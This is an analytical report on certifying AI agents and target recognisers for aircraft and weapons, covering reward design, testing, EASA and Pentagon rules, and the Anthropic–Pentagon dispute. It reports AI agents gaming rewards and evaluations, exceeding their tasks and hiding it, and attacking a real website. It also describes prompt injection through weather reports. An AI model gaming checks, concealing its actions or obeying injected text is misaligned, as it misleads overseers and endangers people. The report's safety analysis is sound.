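An aircraft's computer cannot imitate the acceleration of a launch, so the warhead should remain safe even if an agent sends every command it can while the missile is still on its rail. Engineers can show this without examining the agent. The argument is weaker for electronic fuzes, which use their own logic to determine whether the missile has launched. Designers have to assure that logic separately and isolate it from the rest of the weapon. The fuze also provides this protection only before launch and early in the flight. After a proper launch, the conditions for arming are met whatever the missile is flying towards, so the fuze does not protect against a badly chosen target.

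## Agents that choose their own actions

A fuze can be built not to respond to an agent's commands before launch, but the engines and control surfaces must respond to them if the agent is to fly the aircraft. Certifying an agent takes more evidence than certifying a network that only recognises objects, largely because the agent's outputs change its later inputs.

Suppose a landing agent makes ten decisions a second during the last minute of an approach, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of being bad. An image recogniser with that error rate would misread an average of 0.6 of its 600 images, and tracking software could discard the errors. A bad steering decision, however, moves the aircraft, possibly to a position the agent rarely met in training, where its next decision is more likely to be bad. In the worst case, every decision after the first mistake is also bad, and an average of 149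 of the 600 decisions are bad. A well-trained agent should do much better than this, but its error rate per decision is of little use without a measurement of how well it recovers from mistakes.

Agents are also harder to test than recognisers, which developers can run on stored images from any flight. A recorded flight shows only what followed the pilot's actions, so if the agent would have turned left where the pilot turned right, the rest of the recording doesn't show how the agent would have performed. Developers therefore have to run new flights for each version, in a simulator or in the air.

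The agent's goal can also be wrong. A recogniser is trained on images labelled with the right answer, but an agent has only a reward or an instruction, and either may omit something the people who wrote it took for granted.

### How a reward can teach the wrong manoeuvre

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes the usual training cycle for an agent that handles simulated traffic. Applied to a simplified dogfight, in which the agent attacks from behind with a gun, the cycle runs as follows:

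1. The simulator supplies the state, such as the distance to the other aircraft, the closing speed and the altitude.
2. The policy, a neural network, gives each possible action a probability, and the program picks one at random in those proportions. The randomness makes it try different tactics.
3. The simulator works out where both aircraft will be a tenth of a second later.
4. A formula written by the designers turns the result into a reward.
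5. After many fights, the training program adjusts the network so that actions followed by high total rewards become more likely.

When training ends, the developers freeze the policy.

Suppose the designers award 100 points for a simulated kill, subtract one point per second, and subtract 50 points for coming within 1,000 feet of the other aircraft. The invented figures below compare three tactics.

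| Tactic | Chance of a kill | Time taken | Chance of coming too close | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush in | 95% | 15 seconds | 30% | 65 |
| Approach under control | 85% | 40 seconds | 1% | 44.5 |
| Stay away | 0% | 60 seconds | 0% | −60 |

Training will favour the rush, which comes dangerously close in nearly a third of fights. The formula deducts as many points for a near-collision as for a 50-second delay, which nobody intended. The controlled approach scores best once the penalty exceeds about 121 points, but above about 10,500 points the agent scores best by staying away and never attacking. The designers could find a sensible penalty here because the table lists every tactic, but in real training the agent also tries tactics that nobody has listed.

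The discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, can also be set wrongly. If the factor is 0.99 per decision and the agent makes ten decisions a second, a reward one minute ahead counts for 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.24 percent, of its value. A 1,000-point penalty for hitting the ground then counts for only 2.4 points when the agent chooses a manoeuvre that will cause a crash a minute later. With a factor of 0.999, it counts for about 550. A reviewer who sees the penalty but not the discount factor could easily overestimate how strongly the agent is trained to avoid the ground.

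The simulator can also miss violations if it checks separation too rarely. If it checks every two seconds, two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour can cross the whole forbidden zone between checks. The simulator would score such passes well, so training would encourage them.

A high score shows that the agent has learned what the formula rewards. To check whether the formula is right, evaluators need measurements that are not part of it, such as the lowest altitude in each fight, and pilots need to watch some of the highest-scoring flights.

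### From the simulator to the aircraft

*Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, an American company that supplied agents for the X-62A tests, describes how the company's agents flew millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of improving opponents. In early test flights, pilots found the AI too aggressive as it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. The engineers added it to the training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately. Experienced pilots knew this requirement, but apparently nobody had written it down for the agent.

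Shield AI set separate standards for tactics and safety. It expected agents to win more than 90 percent of fights they started with an advantage and to lose fewer than 10 percent of those they started at a disadvantage. A fight had to stop if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. An agent could meet the tactical targets while often breaking these limits, so a regulator would need both sets of results. The company gives the targets but not its agents' scores.

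It also concluded that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one". This is a bigger problem for an agent than for a fixed program, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including behavior that exploits mistakes in the simulator. In the invented dogfight, suppose the penalty for coming too close is 200 points. If the rush has its true 30 percent chance of coming too close, it scores 20 and the controlled approach scores 43. If that chance is only 5 percent in the simulator, the rush scores 70 there and the agent learns to rush, even though the reward is now reasonable.

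Developers can reduce this risk by randomly varying the simulated aircraft's weight, control delays, sensor noise and wind, so the policy cannot rely on exact values. This protects only against the differences they thought to vary. They can get better evidence by recording the path the simulator predicts from a given starting position, then flying the same case and comparing the two paths. Similar win rates would be weaker evidence, since the agent might win in the real aircraft by flying in a different and more dangerous way.

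Published assurance methods still deal with much simpler machines than aircraft or weapon systems. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building safety arguments about trained models and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without hitting anything.

### Possible safety gains, and EASA's proposed terms

Agents could make some flying safer. If two aircraft are closing at 1,200 miles per hour, the distance between them shrinks by 1,760 feet in the second a pilot might take to react. An agent can respond within a tenth of a second, and it does not lose consciousness in a hard turn. *LeRAAT* (2025), a study of a language-model adviser for pilots, cites research finding that human factors contributed to about 75 percent of aviation accidents and incidents.

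That figure does not measure the share of accidents an agent would prevent, because accident records leave out the flights that pilots saved and an agent would make errors of its own. The pilots' federation IFALPA makes part of this case in *AI in Civil Aviation*, which notes that people can react to unpredictable situations and warns that blind "faith" in AI would itself create safety risks.

Under the proposed Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper, an applicant who demonstrates a "net safety benefit" could have the required assurance level reduced by one, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide to the paper's opening chapters. An EASA board would decide each case, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. This seems reasonable in principle, since refusing a safer system also leads to deaths. But the applicant would have to show the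 benefit with much the same test and simulator data that are already hard to trust, and the component would then receive a lighter review.

EASA's requirements for complete and representative data also apply to training scenarios, which largely replace labelled images in reinforcement learning. A developer would therefore have to account for the range of opponents, weather and faults in the simulator. The reward deserves the same scrutiny because it determines what the agent learns from those scenarios.

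The proposal also offers two forms of oversight for level 3 systems, which have full authority to decide and act. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. This works only if the system can detect its own failure early enough, which an agent pursuing the wrong goal would have no reason to do. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors the system in place of a person. Like a run-time monitor, it would have difficulty judging tactics or other goals that nobody can reduce to numerical limits. EASA also tells other authorities to ask who remains responsible for an action under advanced automation, which testing cannot determine.

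EASA would let applicants gather experience in "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real data before anyone relies on it. This provides excellent evidence about a recogniser. But if an agent's commands never reach the controls, each of its decisions starts from wherever the pilot has flown the aircraft, so the trial cannot show how the agent's mistakes would build up.

### Language models as cockpit assistants

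Language-model agents get their goals from text, and companies mostly propose them as advisers. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) reports that Airbus signed an agreement in May with the French AI company Mistral.

FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, is designed to support pilots through a whole decision. According to Ryan, it was one of ten finalists chosen from 50 submissions to a competition that EASA held in September 2026. Kairós Aeroespacial's *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System* describes six steps that many airlines already teach: facts, options, risks, decision, execution and check. If there were smoke in the cockpit, for example, the system would analyse live data and guide the crew through each step. The company says that the pilot remains the decision-maker, and lists validation in an Airbus A350 simulator as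 a step before airlines use the system. It does not say in its brochure whether the system uses a language model.

If a decision aid of this kind did use one, several problems would arise that a runway network does not have:

- **Open-ended input.** A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10¹⁵⁰ different messages of 50 words. Developers cannot divide these into boxes and count examples, as they can with light and weather.
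- **Wording.** "Smoke in the cockpit, where can we land?" and "fumes up front, nearest suitable airport?" should produce the same answer. Testers can put each emergency to the model in dozens of ways and measure how often the advice changes.
- **Invented facts.** The model may state a believable runway length that is wrong. Many designs use retrieval, in which a program finds relevant passages in approved manuals and adds them to the model's input. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) notes that this reduces invention, but the model can still misread a passage or receive the wrong one.
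- **Hidden instructions.** A weather report or airport notice could contain text that the model treats as a command. The security company Gray Swan organised a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 leading models. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, "no model came out clean".
- **Supplier updates.** If the model runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier may replace it, and the earlier tests then describe a different product.

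Running a fixed copy on the aircraft would prevent unannounced updates. Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, built such an assistant, MATE, from three openly available models. Three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated its answers to five questions, and the models' averages ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of five. If every pilot rated every answer, each average comes from 15 ratings, and the best and worst models differ by six points in total. The pilots were satisfied with MATE's speed and thought the relevance of the retrieved passages most needed improvement. These results are encouraging for a training aid, but the ratings do not show whether a crew would notice a wrong answer under pressure.

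### Evidence for advice, actions and commands

The evidence should depend on how the model's output is used. In the smoke emergency, the same aid might advise the crew, carry out a checklist item or steer the aircraft.

| Output | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests three airports, with the risks of each | Facts agree with current databases; advice is stable under rewording; crews in a simulator catch planted errors in time |
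| Checklist action | Switches off a ventilation fan | The evidence for advice, plus a fixed list of permitted actions, conventional code that checks whether each action is safe at that moment, tests with hidden instructions, and crew confirmation of anything irreversible |
| Flight command | Starts a descent towards an airport | The evidence for actions, plus a worst-case response time, an independent monitor of terrain and traffic, a backup that can finish the flight, and a dangerous-failure rate low enough for the severity |

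Advice needs more evidence than its position in the table suggests, because its effect depends on how the crew uses it. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares two designs with professional pilots. One recommends a decision, and the other supports the pilot continuously while the pilot works towards one. The researchers expected continuous support to reduce over-reliance but take longer, which matters in an emergency such as smoke in the cockpit.

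A study by DLR (2025) shows how to measure such effects. Pilots faced each of three flight situations twice, once with a digital assistant and once without, while researchers recorded where they directed their attention. Giving pilots wrong advice on some flights would show how often they follow it.

The simplest remedy is probably to keep the language model from issuing flight commands. It could propose a destination, and after the crew accepts, a conventional flight-management computer could calculate and check the route. EASA's proposal would allow ready-made language models only under strict limits on how critical their function may be.

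### What cheating in tests means for flying

General-purpose agents have broken requirements that nobody wrote down. The US standards agency NIST searched records of earlier evaluations for cheating and found agents that had solved a task using information they were not supposed to have. It warned that its figures reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

Even an exact rate of cheating per test run would not be a failure rate per flight hour. To get one, an engineer would need to multiply three numbers:

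tempting situations per hour × chance of cheating in each × chance that the cheating is dangerous

Test runs estimate only how often an agent cheats in a tempting situation. Suppose that it cheats 1 percent of the time and that one cheat in ten is dangerous. If a tempting situation arises once in 1,000 flight hours, the result is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If ten arise every hour, the result is 10⁻², which is 10,000 times higher. The engineer would have to find out how often such situations arise in cockpit tasks, and even the cheating rate measured in tests may not hold in a cockpit.

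The detected cases still show that an agent can pass a check without doing the work that the check was supposed to represent. A cockpit agent told to complete a checklist might mark an item as done without confirming it, because the program tests only for the mark.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to hide what it was doing. The list doesn't count uses without incident, so it can't show how often such behavior occurs.

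In a separate group of incidents, testers mistakenly told Claude, a family of AI models from Anthropic, that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model then attacked a real company's website in four runs. An aircraft agent that accepts a "training mode" message could do similar harm if the message appeared in flight, so a physical switch should separate simulated commands from real controls.

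### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a contract dispute drew public attention to the reliability of such models. The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, already used Anthropic's Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, and wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved.

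Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 26 February 2026). He wrote that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons cannot be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops. He did not rule them out permanently, and said they may prove critical to national defence. He said that he had offered the department joint research to make the models more reliable, and that it had not accepted.

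The department mainly disputed Anthropic's authority to set the terms. ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement. He gave the company until the next afternoon to allow all lawful uses, or lose its partnership with the department and be labelled a supply-chain risk. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael accused Amodei of wanting personal control of the US military. An official had earlier called negotiating individual uses with Anthropic impractical, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026).

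The department has a fair point about authority, since elected governments answer for military decisions and commanders cannot ask a supplier's permission during an operation. Amodei agreed that the department makes those decisions, but said that a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Aircraft parts manufacturers do much the same when they state operating limits.

The incidents with general agents support Anthropic's caution about reliability, although they do not measure performance in any weapon. Neither side publicly gave a failure rate for a specific weapon in stated conditions. "Any lawful purpose" is too broad to serve as an operational domain, because a use can be lawful without anyone having tested the model for it. The official quoted by The Decoder said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had been more willing to work with the Pentagon, so Anthropic's refusal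 would not necessarily keep such models out of weapons. The department's own reviewers would then judge the models' reliability under DoD Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.

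## Additional evidence for weapons that select or engage targets

An armed drone can be airworthy and release its missiles cleanly, yet still be unsafe because it attacks the wrong vehicle. For an airworthiness authority, any death aboard or on the ground is a failure. Weapons are often meant to kill, so their reviewers have to ask whether a weapon harmed only those its operators meant to harm. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls this failure an "unintended engagement" and defines it as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow.

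A weapon can also attack the right target at the wrong time, for example after a bus has pulled up beside it or a ceasefire has begun, or go off when nobody ordered an attack. Hardware barriers in the fuze and launcher protect fairly well against accidental release before launch, but they do not prevent the weapon from mistaking a tractor for a tank. Holding fire can also be dangerous, because a defensive weapon may then let a missile through.

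Unlike the bad weather that a landing network must handle, an enemy will search for a weapon's weak points. Suppose a target recogniser misreads one vehicle in 1,000. If the enemy finds a paint pattern that causes the mistake, they can paint it on all their vehicles, and the error rate for those vehicles may approach 100 percent. An error rate measured on representative images is therefore valid only until the enemy adapts. The directive lists jamming, decoys, false signals, cyber-attacks and supply-chain tampering as causes of failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes.

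### Severity and control in MIL-STD-882E

US military programmes analyse hazards under MIL-STD-882E, a system safety standard from 2012. Engineers list the possible mishaps, rate each for severity and probability, reduce the risks they can, and ask an official to accept the remaining risk. A mishap is an event that causes unintentional death, injury or loss, so a missile strike that kills its intended target does not count as one.

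| Severity | Worst credible result |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A death, permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | An injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Anything less |

A single death is enough to put a hazard in the top category, "catastrophic", whereas the FAA's top class normally involves several deaths. Nearly every hazard that involves attacking the wrong target is therefore catastrophic, and an attack that kills one civilian gets the same severity rating as one that kills fifty.

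For hardware, engineers combine severity with probability. For software, past data are a poor guide to how often a particular function will fail, so the standard replaces probability with five categories based on how much control the software has. The category and the severity together give a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
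|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
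| 4. Influential | Gives safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting on it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and gives no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the work the programme has to do. Index 4 requires safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires deeper testing and an analysis of the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. A programme that skips the work has to record the resulting risk as low at index 4, medium at 3, serious at 2 and high at 1. The programme manager may accept a low or medium risk, but a serious risk needs acceptance from a more senior programme executive and a high risk from the service's top acquisition official.

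This scheme is sensible for conventional software, but its highest level, index 1, suits a trained recogniser poorly. The extra task at that level is to analyse the code, and the same code can run a good network or a bad one. Read literally, the standard would therefore require little more examination of the trained model when it fires the weapon than when it only advises. Reviewers would have to ask separately for the evidence about images, labels and conditions that EASA asks of civil applicants.

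The standard also ranks remedies. Designing the hazard out comes first, followed by changes that reduce it, safety devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. Requiring an operator to double-check each target is a procedure, so it ranks among the weakest protections, although it is often the main one people propose.

### One recogniser, two uses

Suppose a drone's camera images contain 10,000 vehicles in a month, of which 20 are enemy armoured vehicles and the rest are civilian or friendly. A hypothetical recogniser detects 90 percent of the enemy vehicles and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the others. That gives 18 correct alarms and about ten false ones, so roughly 36 percent of its alarms are wrong even though it classifies more than 99.8 percent of vehicles correctly. Patriot crews faced the same problem in 2003 because there were very few enemies in the sky.

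Suppose a recogniser raises ten false alarms a month. If it releases the weapon automatically, there will be ten wrong attacks a month. If it instead advises an operator who has five minutes to check each alarm, a second sensor, and a current map of friendly positions, and the operator catches 95 percent of the false alarms, there will be one wrong attack every two months on average.

Under MIL-STD-882E, the hazard is catastrophic in both uses. The adviser fits software control category 3 and gets software criticality index 2, provided that the operator's other sources are independent. The automatic trigger belongs in category 1 and gets index 1. An abort button could move it to category 2 if someone has time to press it, but the index would stay at 1 because the hazard is catastrophic. The adviser also gets index 1 if the operator has to act at once on what the screen shows, because the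 standard then places it in category 2.

The automatic version needs a false-alarm rate 20 times lower, 0.005 percent, to cause no more wrong attacks than the supervised version. Under the 3/p rule, the evidence required changes as follows.

| Evidence | Advice, with five minutes to check | Automatic release |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 3,000 independent civilian and friendly vehicles with no false alarm | 60,000 with no false alarm |
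| The operator | 60 planted errors in realistic exercises, all caught | No credit for checking individual targets; tests of whether commanders understand what they are authorising |
| Enemy action | Decoys and camouflage, with a record of whether they fool the operator too | The same, from a team that may study the recogniser and keep trying |
| Release | Hardware that blocks firing without the operator's command | Independent code that blocks firing outside a set area and time, or after a set number of shots |

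The supervised version is much easier to support with evidence, largely because arranging 60 planted errors takes less work than arranging 57,000 more vehicles. But multiplying the two error rates assumes that the operator spots the recogniser's mistakes at least as easily as other mistakes. This may be wrong, since a tractor under a tarpaulin could look like a tank to both the recogniser and the operator. Test staff should therefore plant errors that the recogniser has made, rather than ones that are easy to invent.

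Even 60,000 error-free results would not rule out a rate of one wrong attack every two months. A commander willing to accept one wrong attack a year from the automatic version would need about 360,000 of them.

The evidence should include how long operators have to check each target, because that time can shrink in use. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran in 2026, or one every 86 seconds on average. A single team could have checked very little in that time, but ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes for each attack. NOTUS also describes a mistaken US strike on an Iranian girls' school that had been listed as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. More time would not have revealed the error to an operator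 who checked the target against the same list.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a weapon sent to attack any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous. The directive uses "autonomous" more broadly than MIL-STD-882E, which reserves the word for software that nothing can safely interrupt. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the directive's definitions need updating because people still disagree about what an autonomous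 weapon is.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For the automatic recogniser, that judgement might mean choosing the valley, the hour and the type of target. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

Both kinds of weapon need rigorous verification and realistic testing, whichever purchasing route the programme uses. Tests must include an adaptive enemy who takes practical countermeasures, repeated cyber-attacks, and a search for unexpected behaviour. The directive requires only "sufficient confidence" and doesn't specify a failure rate or number of trials. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A programme and its reviewers can therefore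 disagree about how much testing is enough without either contradicting the directive.

The weapon also has to finish an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it has to stop or ask an operator for more input. These limits improve safety by reducing the number of harmless vehicles the weapon encounters. A weapon using the hypothetical recogniser would make about ten wrong attacks if it roamed for a month among 10,000 vehicles. If it were limited to one stretch of road for an hour, with 20 harmless vehicles present, it would make an expected 0.02 wrong attacks, or one in every 50 such missions. Conventional software can enforce the time and area limits without relying on the recogniser, though it needs a position source that the enemy cannot easily fake.

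After the first round of operational testing, the programme has to keep collecting data and test later changes to make sure that those changes have not weakened critical safety features. Each new operating state, such as a new attack mode, needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require testing the whole weapon again. Reviewers also need evidence that engineers can reprogram the system quickly to correct bad behaviour. Quick reprogramming is useful when an enemy adopts a new paint pattern, but a retrained recogniser may lose accuracy on vehicles it used to classify correctly, so fast updates are safe only if testing is also fast.

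### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most autonomous weapons need two approvals from senior officials in addition to the ordinary purchasing process. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must confirm, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that adequate test plans exist. Before fielding, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment must confirm that the tests have been realistic, that operators understand the controls, and that someone will monitor changes in the system's data and surroundings. A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially from the approved version's.

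Several types of weapon are exempt from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed sites, vehicles, ships or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same restriction on targets;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

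Exempt systems must still meet the testing requirements. The exemptions are reasonable where a person cannot respond to dozens of incoming missiles in time, but an exempt system can still kill people. Patriot protects staffed sites against missile attack, so a new system like it would probably qualify for an exemption. In 2003, Patriot batteries killed three people aboard two friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified as missiles.

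In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior reviews at the request of one of the reviewing officials. The waiver does not cover the separate section on testing. This is the right choice because, in an emergency, a commander loses less by going without the reviews than without the test results.

The directive covers only weapon systems. It applies to a missile launcher's built-in recogniser that suggests targets to the crew, but seems not to apply to a planning program that suggests the same targets on an office computer. The program's suggestions could be just as deadly, and an officer may see less of the evidence behind them.

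### Weapon safety boards and legal reviews

Before a US service can field the weapon, that service's safety board examines the hazard analyses and test results, usually several times during a programme. The Navy's board has a separate panel for software, and boards can review a weapon jointly if more than one service will use it. The boards are well qualified to judge whether a software fault could arm or launch the hypothetical weapon. Judging whether 60,000 test vehicles resemble the traffic in a future war takes different expertise, and a board without it may accept the developer's description of the data.

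Lawyers must also approve the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense's own policy requires similar reviews. The directive requires a preliminary legal review before an autonomous weapon is developed and a completed one before it is fielded.

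A central question is whether the weapon can be aimed at a particular military target, because the law forbids weapons that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. Lawyers can largely answer this for a rifle from its design, but for the recogniser they need test results broken down by terrain, weather and the kinds of civilian vehicle present. They might find automatic release lawful against ships in open sea but unlawful in a city, and limit their approval accordingly. If engineers later retrain the network, the lawyers are in effect reviewing a different weapon, even if its exterior is unchanged.

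Even after a weapon receives a favourable review, an attack with it is lawful only if the commander distinguishes civilians from combatants, takes precautions, and weighs expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Article 36 sets up no inspection body, and governments do not have to publish their reviews. Few do, so outsiders can rarely tell what error rate a government's lawyers considered acceptable.

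Britain is a party to the protocol, so Article 36 binds it. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which sets rules for all the ministry's AI projects. Each defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and its teams must assess ethical risks. More serious risks need approval from more senior people. Existing safety rules and legal reviews still apply.

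The American directive covers weapons with autonomous functions, including those that don't use AI. JSP 936 covers AI, including AI outside weapons, so it would apply to the planning program on the office computer. However, JSP 936 has no direct equivalent of the two approvals that nearly every new autonomous weapon needs from named American officials. Neither document sets a general limit on how often a recogniser may be wrong.

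### The order to revise the American rules

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the memorandum also requires annual reviews to keep the policy up to date with AI. One of its stated aims is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) says the memorandum orders a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's safeguards on military AI and closer work with AI companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands.

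The update was due on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a revised directive by 5 December. No public text therefore shows whether it has kept, cut or strengthened the testing requirements in the 2023 version.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected within a week of the order. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time for analysis. He added that an enemy could fool a poorly tested American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the host government would close its bases or airspace to US forces. If that is right, the enemy would gain more from causing a wrong attack than from hiding its own tanks, and testers should try to trick the weapon into attacking civilian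 vehicles as well as into missing its targets.

Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from programs that only recommend targets, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. He asked for answers by 26 June. He had received no reply when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week.

A defence official told NOTUS that people would remain responsible for the use of AI, and that under the directive a human operator had "always been in the loop". The directive's 2023 text does not support the second claim, because it defines autonomous weapons as ones that can select and engage targets with no further human input, and sets out how to approve them. The official may have meant that a person always activates the weapon, but if a recogniser then chooses the targets, that is a much weaker safeguard than having a person check each one.

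Hegseth's argument is about competition. In a January speech quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), he said that for national security the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that new technology can make an AI policy outdated in six months and that the military must be able to respond to its rivals. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the Pentagon's previous update, was not very worried about the revision either. He expects the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, and would prefer Congress to put the requirement for human judgement into law.

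The argument for speed has some merit. If an enemy repaints its vehicles every month, a retest that takes a year leaves troops with a recogniser that no longer works, which is itself a safety problem. But this is a reason to make tests faster, by keeping images, decoys and crews ready for reuse, rather than to accept fewer of them. Horowitz is probably right that units will reject a weapon that often misses its targets, but they may take much longer to notice one that sometimes hits the wrong people, because it may take weeks to identify the dead correctly.

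The number of weapons to review is likely to grow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth issued guidance in November meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Many of these weapons probably already qualify for the exemption for supervised defences, which would leave the boards and the ordinary test programme as the main checks.

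### The Senate's draft for 2027

The Senate's version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy, would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, so a defence secretary could not remove them by rewriting the directive. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would have to report incidents with such weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests. The draft would also forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not define that phrase, so it would mostly repeat the directive's ambiguity on this point.

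Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, is responsible for some of these provisions. She introduced a separate bill on the Pentagon's secure and accountable use of AI, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), three days before the president signed NSPM-11. The draft defence act had not reached the Senate floor in June. Recent defence acts have become law in the second half of December. The 2027 act does not appear to have been enacted by 5 December, so its testing and reporting rules did not yet bind the Pentagon.

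### Public test results and secrecy

Very few results on military target recognition are public, and most come from officials' remarks rather than test reports. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition system that had learned to find a missile from one angle. On images of several missiles from another angle, it was right about 25 percent of the time, while its confidence scores implied 90 percent. An operator who saw only the scores would have trusted the system far too much.

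Soldiers identified tanks with 84 percent accuracy, according to figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps that became public in 2024. Maven, the Pentagon's best-known image-recognition project, was about 60 percent accurate, and below 30 percent in snow. These figures are too old to describe current models. They also didn't include the number of images or the false-alarm rate, so nobody can use them to estimate how many harmless vehicles Maven would have marked as tanks.

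The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a selection of more recent AI projects, including automatic target recognition, in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. According to NPR's summary, GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, not all of them weapons. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, four that their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three that they did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to support percentages for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Officials on a weapon project should know whether anyone will monitor the system, though, because the 2023 directive requires monitoring.

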